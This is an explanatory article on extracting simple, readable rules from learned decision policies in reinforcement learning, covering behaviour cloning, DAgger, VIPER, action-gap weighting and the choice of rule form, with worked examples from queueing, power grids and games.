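# Turning a learned decision policy into a simple rule

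## What is extracted, and what it is meant to keep

Policy extraction, also called policy distillation, replaces a complicated decision procedure with a short one that performs nearly as well. The complicated procedure is usually a neural network trained by trial and error, or a large table that an optimiser has computed. The short one may be a small decision tree, a formula, a few lines of code or a list of priorities. Policy extraction applies to long sequences of decisions in which each choice changes the situation for the next, such as switching lines in a power grid or sending robots to jobs.

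### The decision problem

Merati and Castañón (2025), in *Exhaustive-Serve-Longest Control for Multi-robot Scheduling Systems*, study a problem in which a robot must repeatedly decide which of several queues of tasks to serve next. Time is divided into slots, and in each slot a new task may arrive at any location with a fixed probability. A robot finishes one task per slot while it stays at a location, but moving to another location takes a whole slot, during which it serves no tasks. Each waiting task adds a penalty of one unit per slot.

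The *state* is everything the decision may depend on, here the robot's location and the length of each queue. The *actions* are to serve, to move to another queue, or to idle. The *reward* is a number received after each step, here minus the number of tasks waiting, so fewer waiting tasks mean a higher reward. The *transition* probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The *horizon* is the number of steps, which may cover a single shift or have no end. The problem is called a Markov decision process when the next state depends only on the current state and action.

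A *policy* is a procedure that picks an action from the current state, again and again over time. "Serve the first non-empty queue on the list" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in queue lengths and puts out a destination. The *return* of a policy, written J, is the total reward it collects over an episode, averaged over chance. For long or endless problems people usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

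J = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the size of the discounting effect with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

Two more functions do most of the work in what follows. The value function V(s) is the return a policy can expect from state s onwards. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a once in state s and following the policy after that:

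Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the next states)

The difference between V(s) and Q(s, a) is the reward lost through a single mistake. Suppose the robot stands at a queue with one task left, and a good policy would collect −200 from here on. If the robot leaves at once and follows the good policy from then on, it collects −203, so leaving early loses 3 units. This loss, measured under the good policy, is the *action gap* of leaving. A state in which some available action has a large gap is a *critical state*. In a state where all the gaps are near zero, the choice of action hardly matters.

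### Where the teacher comes from, and why people replace it

The *teacher* is the policy from which a rule is extracted. If the transition probabilities are known and there are few states, a computer can find the best policy exactly by dynamic programming. It starts with a guess at V, replaces each V(s) with the best value any action gives under the current guesses, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

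*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) uses a teacher of this exact kind. An organisation assigns one expert review session per period to one of three workflow stages, and each review may improve both the specialist and the AI at that stage. The specialist and the AI each have three skill levels, so each stage has nine combinations and the whole workflow has 729 states. With five stages, there would be 59,049. The number of states multiplies whenever a problem gains a component, and in many problems nobody knows the transition probabilities.

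The usual approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy using the rewards it gets for its actions, normally in a simulator. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or the Q function. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) describes a fairly typical teacher, trained for 200,000 steps on a small simulated power grid. Its network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and chooses among 219 possible switching actions. Such a teacher is not guaranteed to be optimal, and Dmitruka and Freivalds describe theirs as only partly converged, so a rule extracted from it could perform better than the teacher.

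Dmitruka and Freivalds give the common reasons for not running the teacher itself. Large networks take a lot of computation to run, are hard to fit on constrained hardware, and are opaque to the operators who must answer for a blackout. Speed matters most when decisions are frequent. In *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) use a network to set a search algorithm's parameters at every iteration, where a formula would need only a handful of arithmetic operations. They also want a formula because it applies unchanged to problem sizes on which the network never trained, and because theorists can try to prove how fast the algorithm runs under it, which they cannot realistically do with a matrix of learned weights.

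Some of the reasons for extracting a simple rule are organisational. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, wants a program that a person can read and an optimiser can keep editing. Heydari points out that staff or ordinary workflow software can apply a written priority rule without an optimiser.

### A fixed rule is not a fixed schedule

A short rule can be adaptive even if its wording never changes. Heydari separates a predetermined schedule, which sets the action by date alone, from a rule that takes the current state as its input. Someone can write the second kind before operations begin and never change it, and the actions will still differ from day to day because the states differ.

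The queueing problem shows how much this matters. Merati and Castañón's two-line rule is to serve the current queue until it is empty, then go to the longest queue that no other robot occupies. They prove that no policy does better when all queues have the same arrival rate. In simulations, they also compared it with a timetable, in which each robot cycles through its own locations and stays at each for a fixed, tuned time, and with a first-come-first-served rule, which sends robots towards the task that has waited longest. With two robots and six locations, the discounted waiting costs were as follows.

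| Load | Serve until empty, then longest queue | First come, first served | Tuned timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 70.9 | 71.2 | 293.7 |
| Medium | 241.9 | 299.4 | 677.3 |
| Heavy | 841.5 | 4,142.0 | 2,629.4 |

At medium load, the timetable's cost is nearly three times that of the two-line rule. I think the heavy-load row is more instructive, because first-come-first-served does worse there than the timetable even though it responds to the state at every step. Under first-come-first-served, the robots spend 39% of their time travelling. Responding to the state helps only if the response is good, and the teacher's purpose is to find a good response.

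An older example from the same field is the cμ rule. It scores each non-empty queue by multiplying the cost c of keeping a job waiting by the probability μ that an attempt at service succeeds, and the queue with the highest score is served first. A queue with c = 2 and μ = 0.9 scores 1.8, so it goes ahead of one with c = 3 and μ = 0.5, which scores 1.5. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (Krishnasamy, Arapostathis and colleagues, 2018) uses the rule as its benchmark. The rule is optimal for a single server, but the paper shows that with several servers it can let queues grow without limit even though there is capacity to clear them.

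People derived both of these rules mathematically, without a teacher. Extraction is meant to produce rules of this kind when nobody can derive them.

### Copying, performing, explaining

A *distilled rule* is the simple policy that someone extracts from a teacher and runs in its place. It might be good in three ways, and in practice it can be good in one way but not another.

One is *fidelity*, the share of states in which the rule picks the teacher's action. The figure depends on which states are counted. Garrido-Merchán weights each state by how often the teacher visits it, so disagreements in states the teacher never visits don't count. *TempoNet* (2026) presents a learned scheduler for jobs with deadlines and reports a typical fidelity figure. A one-line priority rule, which combines a job's time to spare with its remaining work, reproduces 91% of the scheduler's choices. That is a close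 match, but it doesn't show whether the other 9% of decisions are near-ties or moments when a deadline is at stake.

The second is return, the total reward the rule earns when run by itself. In the power-grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds extracted a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines 100 larger trees. The single tree matched the teacher's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and the forest in only 63.3%. Yet their mean returns over 100 held-out episodes were practically equal, 5,584 and 5,581, and both beat the teacher's 4,530. An agent that never switches anything earned 1,821. The tree and the forest probably beat the teacher because the half-trained teacher still chose partly at random, while they always make the same choice in the same state, and because their training data came only from stressed states of the grid, where decisions matter.

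Garrido-Merchán reports that on control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, the extracted logic rules copied the network well but earned less reward than decision trees did.

Action gaps explain how both can happen. Garrido-Merchán proves that, in problems with finitely many states, all the return a rule loses comes from the states where it disagrees with the teacher. Each of these states is weighted by how often the teacher visits it and how much more the teacher's action is worth than the rule's. A rule can therefore disagree in a fifth of all states and lose nothing if its actions there are equally good, or disagree in one state out of a hundred and lose nearly everything if that is the state in which the pole falls.

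The third thing is explanation, meaning that a person who reads the rule learns how the teacher works. In the grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds scrambled the inputs one at a time to see which ones each policy depended on. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. An engineer who studied the tree would understand the tree correctly but be wrong about how the network works. That does no harm if the tree controls the grid, because the engineer then needs to understand only the tree. It would be a serious fault if the network stayed in control and the tree served as its official explanation.

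Return is therefore the main test for a rule that replaces the teacher. Heydari also concludes that evaluation has to establish the implemented rule's value, and that resemblance to the original policy is not a substitute. Fidelity is still useful for fitting the rule, because it takes little computation and gives the fitting algorithm a target.

### Two routes from teacher to rule

Some researchers train a readable policy directly, without a teacher. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes these policies, which are interpretable from the start because the learning algorithm searches only among readable ones, from surrogates, which imitate an opaque policy that has already been trained. Extraction produces surrogates, and it can be done in two ways.

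In *extraction by fitting*, an algorithm fits the rule to the teacher's recorded decisions. *ReShap* (2026) does this in the simplest way. It runs the teacher for a number of episodes, records each state visited and the action taken, and fits a decision tree or a regression to the resulting table. This turns a problem about long-run consequences into the ordinary one of predicting an action from a state. The method also scales, and in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 small policies to neural teachers for control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. Refinements such as VIPER, an algorithm for extracting decision trees, give more weight to the states where mistakes do the most harm. Someone still has to choose the *rule class* beforehand, which is the set of forms the rule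 may take, such as trees of depth four or formulas with three constants.

In *extraction by inspection*, a person studies the teacher's behaviour and writes the rule. Heydari examined the optimal review policy and noticed that reviews generally went to the stage with the least accurate AI and, when stages tied on accuracy, to the one with the more capable specialist. The rule combines these two observations with a condition for when to stop reviewing. This route works only if there is a pattern and someone spots it. It can also be combined with other routes. Nguyen and colleagues wrote their formulas by hand after studying a trained network, then used a tuning program to adjust the constants.

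### Value retained

Whatever the route, the rule needs a score that shows how much of the learning survived. The natural comparison is with the *baseline*, the simple policy that people would use if nothing had been learned:

value retained = (J(rule) − J(baseline)) / (J(teacher) − J(baseline))

Heydari scores the review rule with this formula, using the best review schedule that could be fixed in advance as the baseline. J(rule) has to be measured by running the rule on its own, so that the score reflects the consequences of the rule's own choices.

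In an invented example, the baseline earns 60, the teacher 100 and the rule 92. The teacher gains 40 over the baseline and the rule gains 32, so the rule retains 32/40, or 80%, of the value. The rule's return is also 92% of the teacher's, but this plain ratio is less informative, even though it is higher. If every episode gave a bonus of 900 whatever the policy did, the three returns would become 960, 1,000 and 992. The plain ratio would rise to 99.2% although no decision had changed, while the value retained would stay at 80%.

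The choice of baseline, by contrast, changes the score considerably. Kohler and colleagues rescale returns so that a randomly acting agent scores 0 and the teacher scores 1, which is the same formula with a very weak baseline. In the invented case, the rule would retain 72/80, or 90%, if random action earned 20, but only 7/15, or about 47%, if the baseline were a well-tuned simple policy that earned 85. A percentage of value retained therefore means little without knowing the baseline.

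The score exceeds 100% when the rule outperforms its teacher and falls below zero when the rule does worse than the baseline. It becomes unstable when the teacher barely improves on the baseline, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero, and small errors in measuring any of the three returns can change the score a lot.

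## Imitating the teacher where mistakes matter

The simplest way to extract a rule by fitting is to search the rule class for the rule that disagrees least often with the teacher's recorded decisions. This is usually called behaviour cloning, or plain copying.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) still uses plain copying to turn the neural controllers of a team of communicating agents into decision trees. The trees are trained to match 100,000 decisions from 1,000 episodes, and each decision counts the same. They are too large to be simple rules, with about 1,800 internal nodes per agent at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

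### How errors compound

The record covers only the states that the teacher visits. If the copy makes a mistake, it may land in a state the teacher would never have reached. The record has no examples from there, so the copy is likely to make another mistake, which may take it even further from the states the teacher visits.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a worst-case bound that two of them had proved earlier. If an episode lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits, the copy's total cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. Roughly, there are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and a first mistake can spoil up to T further steps. With 100 steps and one disagreement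 per thousand states, the copy makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per episode along the teacher's path, but its extra cost can reach 10. The bound is tight, meaning that plain copying does this badly on some problems.

More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart in a racing game, on a track floating in space, and fitted a linear controller to the recorded steering. The controller kept falling off no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike and gave it little chance to learn how to recover. They saw the same problem in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a near-optimal planning program. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the copy, which often ended up pressed against one, had no examples of how to get free.

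### Asking the teacher about the rule's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Like plain copying, it starts by fitting a rule to a record of the teacher's decisions. It then runs the rule for some episodes, looks up what the teacher would have done in each state the rule reached, adds these answers to the data, and fits a new rule to everything collected so far. After several rounds, it returns the rule that did best in validation. The training data therefore include situations that the rule's own errors create.

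In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points, and after 15 rounds the controller no longer fell off the track. With an earlier method, which mixed the policies from all rounds at random, the controller still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., where a stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's controller covered 2,980 units on average. The average rose to 3,030 when the planner kept control part of the time in the early rounds, probably because Mario spent less time stuck in one place and the data were more varied.

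DAgger needs a teacher that can provide an action for any state. This is hard for a human expert, who would have to label thousands of odd situations, but it suits policy extraction well because the teacher is a program and each query takes only computation.

The guarantee also improves. If the rule disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states that the rule itself visits, its extra cost is at most uTε. Here u is the largest action gap anywhere, which is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant. With u = 2, the extra cost in the example above is at most 0.2 instead of 10. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u is as large as T and the bound is again T²ε.

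More recent theory is more favourable to plain copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study copies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a copy more the less probability it gives the teacher's action. They prove that the performance gap between copy and teacher need grow no faster than in proportion to T, even if the copy learns only from a fixed record. This result assumes that the teacher always takes the same action in the same state and that the copy uses the same parameters at every step. They also show that querying the teacher can't improve on this without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did not get relatively worse as episodes grew longer.

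Their main results assume, however, that the teacher belongs to the class of policies from which the copy is chosen. This is reasonable when one large neural network copies another, but a tree of depth four can almost never match a neural teacher exactly. A small rule will disagree with the teacher somewhere, however much data it is trained on, so compounding errors remain a concern and it matters a great deal where the disagreements occur.

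### Where the lost return comes from

DAgger in its basic form still counts all disagreements equally. Suppose a small tree has room for one more split. One candidate split would correct 90 recorded states in which the mistake lowers the return by 0.1 units, and another would correct 10 states in which it lowers the return by 50. An algorithm that counts disagreements would choose the first and recover 9 units, although the second would have recovered 500. A large tree could include both splits, so how the fitting algorithm weighs mistakes matters more for smaller rules.

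The right price for each mistake follows from an exact identity, which takes only a few lines to derive. Consider a series of mixed policies. The policy H₀ follows the teacher throughout. H₁ follows the rule for one step and the teacher after that, H₂ follows the rule for two steps, and so on up to H_T, which is the rule itself. The total loss of return is the sum of the losses between neighbours in the series:

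J(teacher) − J(rule) = [J(H₀) − J(H₁)] + [J(H₁) − J(H₂)] + … + [J(H_T₋₁) − J(H_T)]

Two neighbours differ at a single step. Up to that step both follow the rule, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities. At that step one takes the teacher's action and the other takes the rule's, and from then on both follow the teacher. The difference in their returns is therefore the action gap of the rule's choice, averaged over the states that the rule reaches at that step. Adding up all the steps gives

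J(teacher) − J(rule) = sum over steps t of the average of [V(s) − Q(s, rule(s))]

where V and Q are the teacher's value functions and the average at each step runs over the states the rule visits. With discounting, the gap at step t is multiplied by γᵗ.

In the queueing problem, leaving a queue one task too early had an action gap of 3. If a rule makes the robot leave early like this twice per shift, and all its other actions have a gap of zero, it loses exactly 6 units per shift compared with the teacher. If the teacher is not optimal, some gaps are negative, and a rule that takes enough actions with negative gaps outperforms the teacher.

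Garrido-Merchán's version of this result weights states by how often the teacher visits them. It is also exact, provided each action's value is calculated with the rule making all later decisions. The version here is easier to use for fitting because the teacher's Q function often exists already, whereas values under the rule change every time the algorithm refits the rule.

DAgger's bound also follows from the identity. The gap is zero wherever the rule agrees with the teacher and at most u wherever it disagrees. The rule disagrees Tε times per episode on average, so the loss is at most uTε. The bound counts every disagreement as a loss of u, which makes it very loose when most disagreements cause little loss.

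### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built the action gap into DAgger. They wanted decision trees small enough to prove things about, and found that DAgger's trees were much larger than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum runs over all available actions. This is the action gap of the worst action, so it is large in critical states and zero where nothing the rule does can matter. The full algorithm goes as follows.

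1. Start with an empty dataset and take the teacher as the current policy.
2. Run the current policy for M episodes and record every state it visits, together with the action the teacher would take there.
3. Add these pairs to the dataset.
4. Draw a new training set from the whole dataset, choosing each pair with probability proportional to w(s).
5. Fit a decision tree to the new training set with CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm, and make this tree the current policy.
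6. Repeat from step 2 until there are N trees, and return the one that does best in validation.

Apart from the weights, this is DAgger. The resampling in step 4 lets an ordinary tree-growing program, which only counts errors, minimise the weighted error without modification. A state with weight 30 appears about 60 times as often in the training set as an equally common state with weight 0.5, so errors on it count about 60 times as much.

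Computing the weights requires a Q function. Teachers trained with methods such as deep Q-learning already have one, because the network estimates Q directly. For teachers that only output action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability. An action with probability 0.001 then has a value of −6.9 and one with probability 0.3 has −1.2, so a state gets a high weight when the network gives some action a very low probability. This measures the network's confidence, which is only a stand-in for how much a mistake would matter, because a network can be very confident about a choice that hardly affects the outcome.

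Bastani and colleagues analyse a general version of the method called Q-DAgger. They prove that its extra cost is at most about Tε plus a term that hardly grows with T. This bound does not have the factor u that appears in DAgger's, but its ε is a different quantity. Here ε is the average error weighted by how serious each mistake is, so the improvement over DAgger's bound depends on where the rule errs.

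Suppose a 200-step episode is worth 200 units, and the worst possible mistake forfeits all of them. A rule disagrees with the teacher in 1% of the states it visits, but the worst action in any of those states loses only 0.5 units. DAgger's bound is 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400, twice what the whole episode is worth. The weighted bound is 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1. If the worst action in those states lost all 200 units instead, the weighted bound would also be 400. Mistakes can be this serious when balancing a pole on a cart, because all later reward is lost once the pole falls.

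This guarantee doesn't strictly cover the trees that VIPER produces. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the rule's parameters, so that refitting on the growing dataset has known long-run properties. Decision trees have no such loss, and CART chooses each split greedily rather than searching for the best overall tree. Bastani and colleagues say that this part of VIPER is a heuristic. The proof also requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of the episode length, while their Pong experiment used 80. The identity holds for any rule, including trees, so it still correctly measures the harm done by a tree's mistakes, but VIPER isn't guaranteed to find the tree whose mistakes do the least harm.

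### A good copy that earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues include a small problem in which counting disagreements picks the wrong rule. Suppose nineteen positions lie in a row, numbered from −9 to 9, and the agent starts at 0 with up to 30 steps. Moving down from position −8 gives a reward of 30 and ends the episode. Position 9, at the right-hand end, gives a reward of 29.5, and position −9, at the left-hand end, gives none. The only move from either end is off the row, which also ends the episode. The teacher moves left eight times, then down, and collects 30.

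The rule class contains only two rules, "always go left" and "always go right". Each takes ten moves, nine to reach its end of the row and one to step off.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that match the teacher's | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sum of action gaps | 30 | 0.5 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

Always going left matches the teacher everywhere except at position −8, where it goes past the prize. Always going right disagrees with the teacher at every position until the last. Most of those disagreements lose no return, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the prize in time. Only the step from 8 to 9 has a gap, of 0.5, because it gives 29.5 when 30 was still available. In both columns, the gaps add up to exactly the return that the rule loses.

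Using VIPER's weights would not reveal the better rule here, though. In this problem, an unavailable move, such as moving down from position 3, ends the episode with nothing. The worst action therefore loses 30 at every position where either rule loses anything, so all of these positions get the same weight. Resampling leaves their proportions unchanged, and "always left" still looks like the better copy. This example supports scoring a rule by the gap of the action it actually takes. VIPER's weight is an upper limit on that gap, and it helps only as far as the worst action indicates how bad the rule's likely mistakes are.

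### What VIPER achieved in 2018

It was a good enough guide in Pong. The teacher was a deep Q-network that played the Atari game from screen images and won every point, for a score of 21. The trees instead received seven numbers describing the ball and the player's paddle, which made the task much easier. Bastani and colleagues then looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score, both with VIPER and with DAgger's equal weights.

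| Score in Pong (−21 to 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER thus needed about a tenth as many nodes to produce a perfect player. In both columns, the last point required a much larger tree. With VIPER, going from 20 to 21 points took a tree six times as large.

The other tasks were easier. In a toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, a tree of 31 nodes kept the ball in play for the maximum of 250 steps in every test run, although a later check found a starting position from which it could lose. For the pole on a cart, a tree of three nodes (one question and two answers) earned the full 200. A method that trains a tree policy directly, without copying a finished teacher, reached only 104.3 on that task after 200,000 practice runs. The pole result is a good argument for having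 a teacher, but the task is a poor test of how to weight the states because a single question can solve it.

Not all of VIPER's trees were small. The tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, had 9,757 nodes. It got a reward of 4,014, compared with the teacher's 4,189.

The size comparison with DAgger comes from a single game and a single teacher. Bastani and colleagues say the difference is likely due to accuracy in critical states, but they did not test this explanation separately.

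### Pricing every action

VIPER assigns one weight to each state, so it penalizes all wrong actions in that state equally. Suppose the teacher brakes a car in a state where coasting would reduce the reward by 1 and accelerating would reduce it by 100. VIPER gives that state a weight of 100, so a decision tree that coasts receives the same penalty as one that accelerates.

*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the gap of each action instead. It works with the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the gap with its sign reversed. When the paper's method, Dpic, grows a tree, it adds up each action's gaps over the recorded states that fall into a branch and gives the branch the action with the smallest total. In the driving example, a branch may coast where that makes the tree simpler, but it will hardly ever accelerate.

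When the tree is grown this way, scoring splits by how much they reduce the total cost can fail. If both new branches would still choose the same action as before, whichever split is made, then every split reduces the cost by zero. The scores then can't identify a split that would allow better splits further down. Li and colleagues therefore score splits by the entropy of the costs, which favors splits that separate states with different cost patterns, even before they change any decision.

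Li and colleagues also objected to DAgger's way of collecting data. It trains the final tree partly on states that only a half-trained tree visits, which may make the final tree less like the teacher. Dpic instead learns from a fixed record of states the teacher visited. This introduces an error, because the identity averages the gaps over the states the rule visits, not the teacher's. The error is small if the tree is large enough to follow the teacher closely, but not for small trees, so they add a fixed penalty α for every disagreement, whatever its gap, to keep the tree near states in the record.

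They tested trees of six sizes, from 1 to 63 nodes, on three standard control tasks, with ten runs of each. Some version of their method earned the highest return in 15 of the 18 combinations. That count overstates the method's advantage, because four versions of it competed against three alternatives, and they tried five values of α for the versions with a penalty and kept the one with the best return. Several wins were also narrow, such as −82.0 against −82.4 for plain copying on one task.

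In the same results, VIPER's weights did not reliably improve on plain copying when used without DAgger's extra data. On the pole task with 63 nodes, plain copying earned 190.8 and the weights alone earned 167.5. In Pong, with trees limited to a size of 80, the weights scored −7.6 without the extra data and 21.0 with it, so a large part of VIPER's success there seems to come from the DAgger half of the algorithm. Dpic performed about as well as the full VIPER in Pong while using only the teacher's states, and it stayed closer to the teacher's behaviour. It scored 0.087 to VIPER's 0.345 on a measure of distance between the states visited by the tree and those visited by the teacher, where zero means identical.

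Li and colleagues also tried two larger problems with about 200 inputs each, a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator with pedestrians.

| Average return | Fighting game | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 44.3 | 8.5 |
| Plain copying | 187.7 | 15.4 |
| VIPER's weights, no extra data | 189.3 | 15.6 |
| Dpic | 190.8 | 15.5 |
| Dpic with penalty | 195.2 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 194.2 | 16.6 |

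With random play as the baseline, plain copying already retains about 96% of the value in the fighting game and 86% in driving, and Dpic with the penalty raises the driving figure to 94%. The methods rank as the theory predicts, but the advantage over plain copying is small compared with the variation in returns, which have standard deviations of 12 to 19 in the fighting game and around 7 in driving.

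### Learning from a fixed record

Sometimes the teacher is no longer available to answer queries, and all that remains is a log of what it did. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, designed a method for this case. They start from a lower bound on how well a rule performs, adapted from earlier work on improving policies safely. With rewards between 0 and 1, it reads

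J(rule) − J(teacher) ≥ A − D² × γ / (2(1 − γ)³)

A is the rule's expected advantage over the teacher in the states the teacher visits, which is the negative of the average action gap. D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The first term accounts for the value lost through the rule's mistakes in states the teacher visits. The second accounts for the rule reaching different states, since the teacher's record is a poorer guide to where the rule will go the more their behaviour differs.

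The bound is nearly useless as a guarantee for simple rules. With γ = 0.99, the constant in front of D² is 495,000, so a difference of D = 0.01 brings a deduction of about 50, when the return can't exceed 100. If a tree picks a different action from a deterministic teacher in a single state, D is 2 and the deduction is nearly two million. The bound does give a reason to combine copying the teacher everywhere with copying it especially where the advantage indicates that mistakes would greatly reduce the return. Li and colleagues had combined the same two aims by adding a penalty to their trees.

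The resulting algorithm, EXPLAIN, records some of the teacher's episodes once, including the Q value of every action in every state. The rule is a softmax regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs and turns the scores into probabilities. At each step, the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected advantage and reduce the squared difference between the rule's probabilities and the teacher's. A constant η, chosen by hand, sets the importance of copying the teacher and replaces the enormous constant in the bound.

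Dispoto and colleagues compared the combined method with the copying term alone, over six random seeds. Their first task was a pendulum that the controller must keep upright by choosing among 100 numbered actions. The force varies as a sine wave over two full cycles, so different action numbers often produce practically the same push. Plain copying is trained to reproduce the teacher's arbitrary choice among these actions. The combined method isn't required to match that choice, because the advantage is the same for all of them. With records of 3, 5 and 10 episodes, the combined method earned a higher average return with less variation than plain copying. The duplicate actions were deliberately built into the task, so the test suits the method, but near-equivalent actions are common in real problems.

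The second task, with 50 actions, was to rock a car back and forth to get it out of a valley. Copying alone was enough. Small errors do little harm on this task, and the weighting doesn't help when all the gaps are small.

The third example was a trading agent that could buy, sell short or do nothing, based on many features of the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The teacher, an ensemble of trees, used most of the features. The fitted linear rule was to buy if the volume at the best buying price exceeds the volume at the best selling price, and to sell short if it is smaller. Its profits were satisfactory compared with the teacher's, though only in a market without transaction costs. Without those costs, the agent also had little or nothing to gain from planning beyond the next price change. The example shows that weighting by advantage can find a readable rule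 among many inputs, but it doesn't test whether errors compound.

### Using value to place the detail

The teacher's value function can also guide where to add detail to a rule. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) builds a rule from many small linear formulas, each applying in its own region of the state space. After each round of fitting, the algorithm adds regions at states where the teacher's Q function gives the rule's action a low value. The paper compares this with adding regions at random, over 20 runs. In a simulated moon landing, the value-guided version scored 154.8 with 56 formulas, while random placement scored 160.8 with 152 formulas and the teacher scored 161.8. On a harder task with a two-legged walker, the value-guided version scored 226 with 117 formulas and random placement scored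 195 with 364, both far below the teacher's 313.

A state can have a low Q value without a large action gap, however. A walker that is already falling has a low value whatever it does next, so extra formulas for that state are wasted. By the identity, the quantity to select states by is V(s) − Q(s, rule(s)), and using it might save even more formulas.

The gap is easiest to use when the teacher comes from an exact or nearly exact calculation, because Q is then available for every state and action. Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, models a company that serves large language models and must decide each hour which customers get weaker models when its computers are overloaded. Dissatisfied customers may ask again, which adds to the load. Sanabria solves the problem by dynamic programming and then fits one tree of depth three for each class of customer. The fit minimizes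 the action gap of the tree's choice, weighted by how often the solved policy visits each state.

In simulations modelled on Anthropic and OpenAI, the trees cost 0.48% and 0.23% more than the teacher policy. In the one modelled on Google they cost 3.70% less, which is possible because the teacher was computed on a coarse grid and was not exactly optimal. In the Anthropic case, the trees cost $9.44 million a day. A tuned rule that gives everyone a weaker model once the backlog passes a threshold had a daily cost of $992 million and also broke the limit on waiting times. The size of that difference depends heavily on the penalty Sanabria assumes for overload. Each tree has at most eight leaves. The one for ordinary users in the Anthropic case splits first on the demand forecast, so it switches to weaker models before the queue builds up.

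## Choosing the form of the rule

Even with good training data and weights, fitting can find only the best rule within the chosen class. The class limits which policies a rule can express and affects how hard the rule is to fit and whether anyone can read it. The same policy can be short when written in one class and very long in another.

### One policy in three forms

Under Merati and Castañón's queueing rule, a robot serves its current queue until it is empty and then goes to the longest other queue. With only two other queues, A and B, the rule fits in a tree with two tests:

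- If the current queue has tasks in it, serve it.
- Otherwise, go to A if A is longer than B, and to B if not.

As a program, it takes two lines:

```
if tasks_here > 0: serve
else: go to the longest other queue
```

As a formula, it gives every queue a score, and the robot picks the queue with the highest one:

score = length × (1 + 1,000h)

Here h is 1 for the robot's current queue and 0 for the others. A current queue with any tasks in it scores at least 1,001, which beats any other queue of up to 1,000 tasks. An empty current queue scores 0.

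With ten queues, the program and the formula stay the same, but the tree has to find the longest of nine queues by comparing two at a time. That takes at least eight comparisons on every path, so the tree needs at least 256 leaves, plus one for serving. The program stays short only because someone built the expression "longest other queue" into its language. Trees are better at exceptions, because one extra test can change what the robot does during a maintenance window without affecting any other decision, whereas changing a constant in a formula shifts the scores everywhere.

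### Growing a tree

Nearly all tree-growing programs use the greedy procedure described by Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*. The program starts with all the recorded states. If the teacher takes the same action in all of them, they become a leaf. Otherwise the program tries every test of the form "is input i above k?", scores each by how cleanly it separates the actions, splits the states by the best test, and repeats this on both groups. With n states and d inputs there are at most n × d tests, so 10,000 states with 10 inputs give at most 100,000, which a computer can easily check. However, the program never revises a split, and the test that scores best now may lead to a larger tree than another test would have. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case.

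Each test compares a single input with a constant, so every leaf covers a box with sides parallel to the axes. A diagonal boundary therefore needs many leaves. Suppose speed and distance are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the teacher brakes whenever speed exceeds distance. Any box containing two of the ten states where speed equals distance also contains a state in which the teacher brakes, so those ten states need ten separate leaves. By the same argument, the nine states where speed is one above distance need nine more. The tree therefore needs 19 leaves to do what the single test "speed − distance > 0" does. If each input had 100 values, it would need 199.

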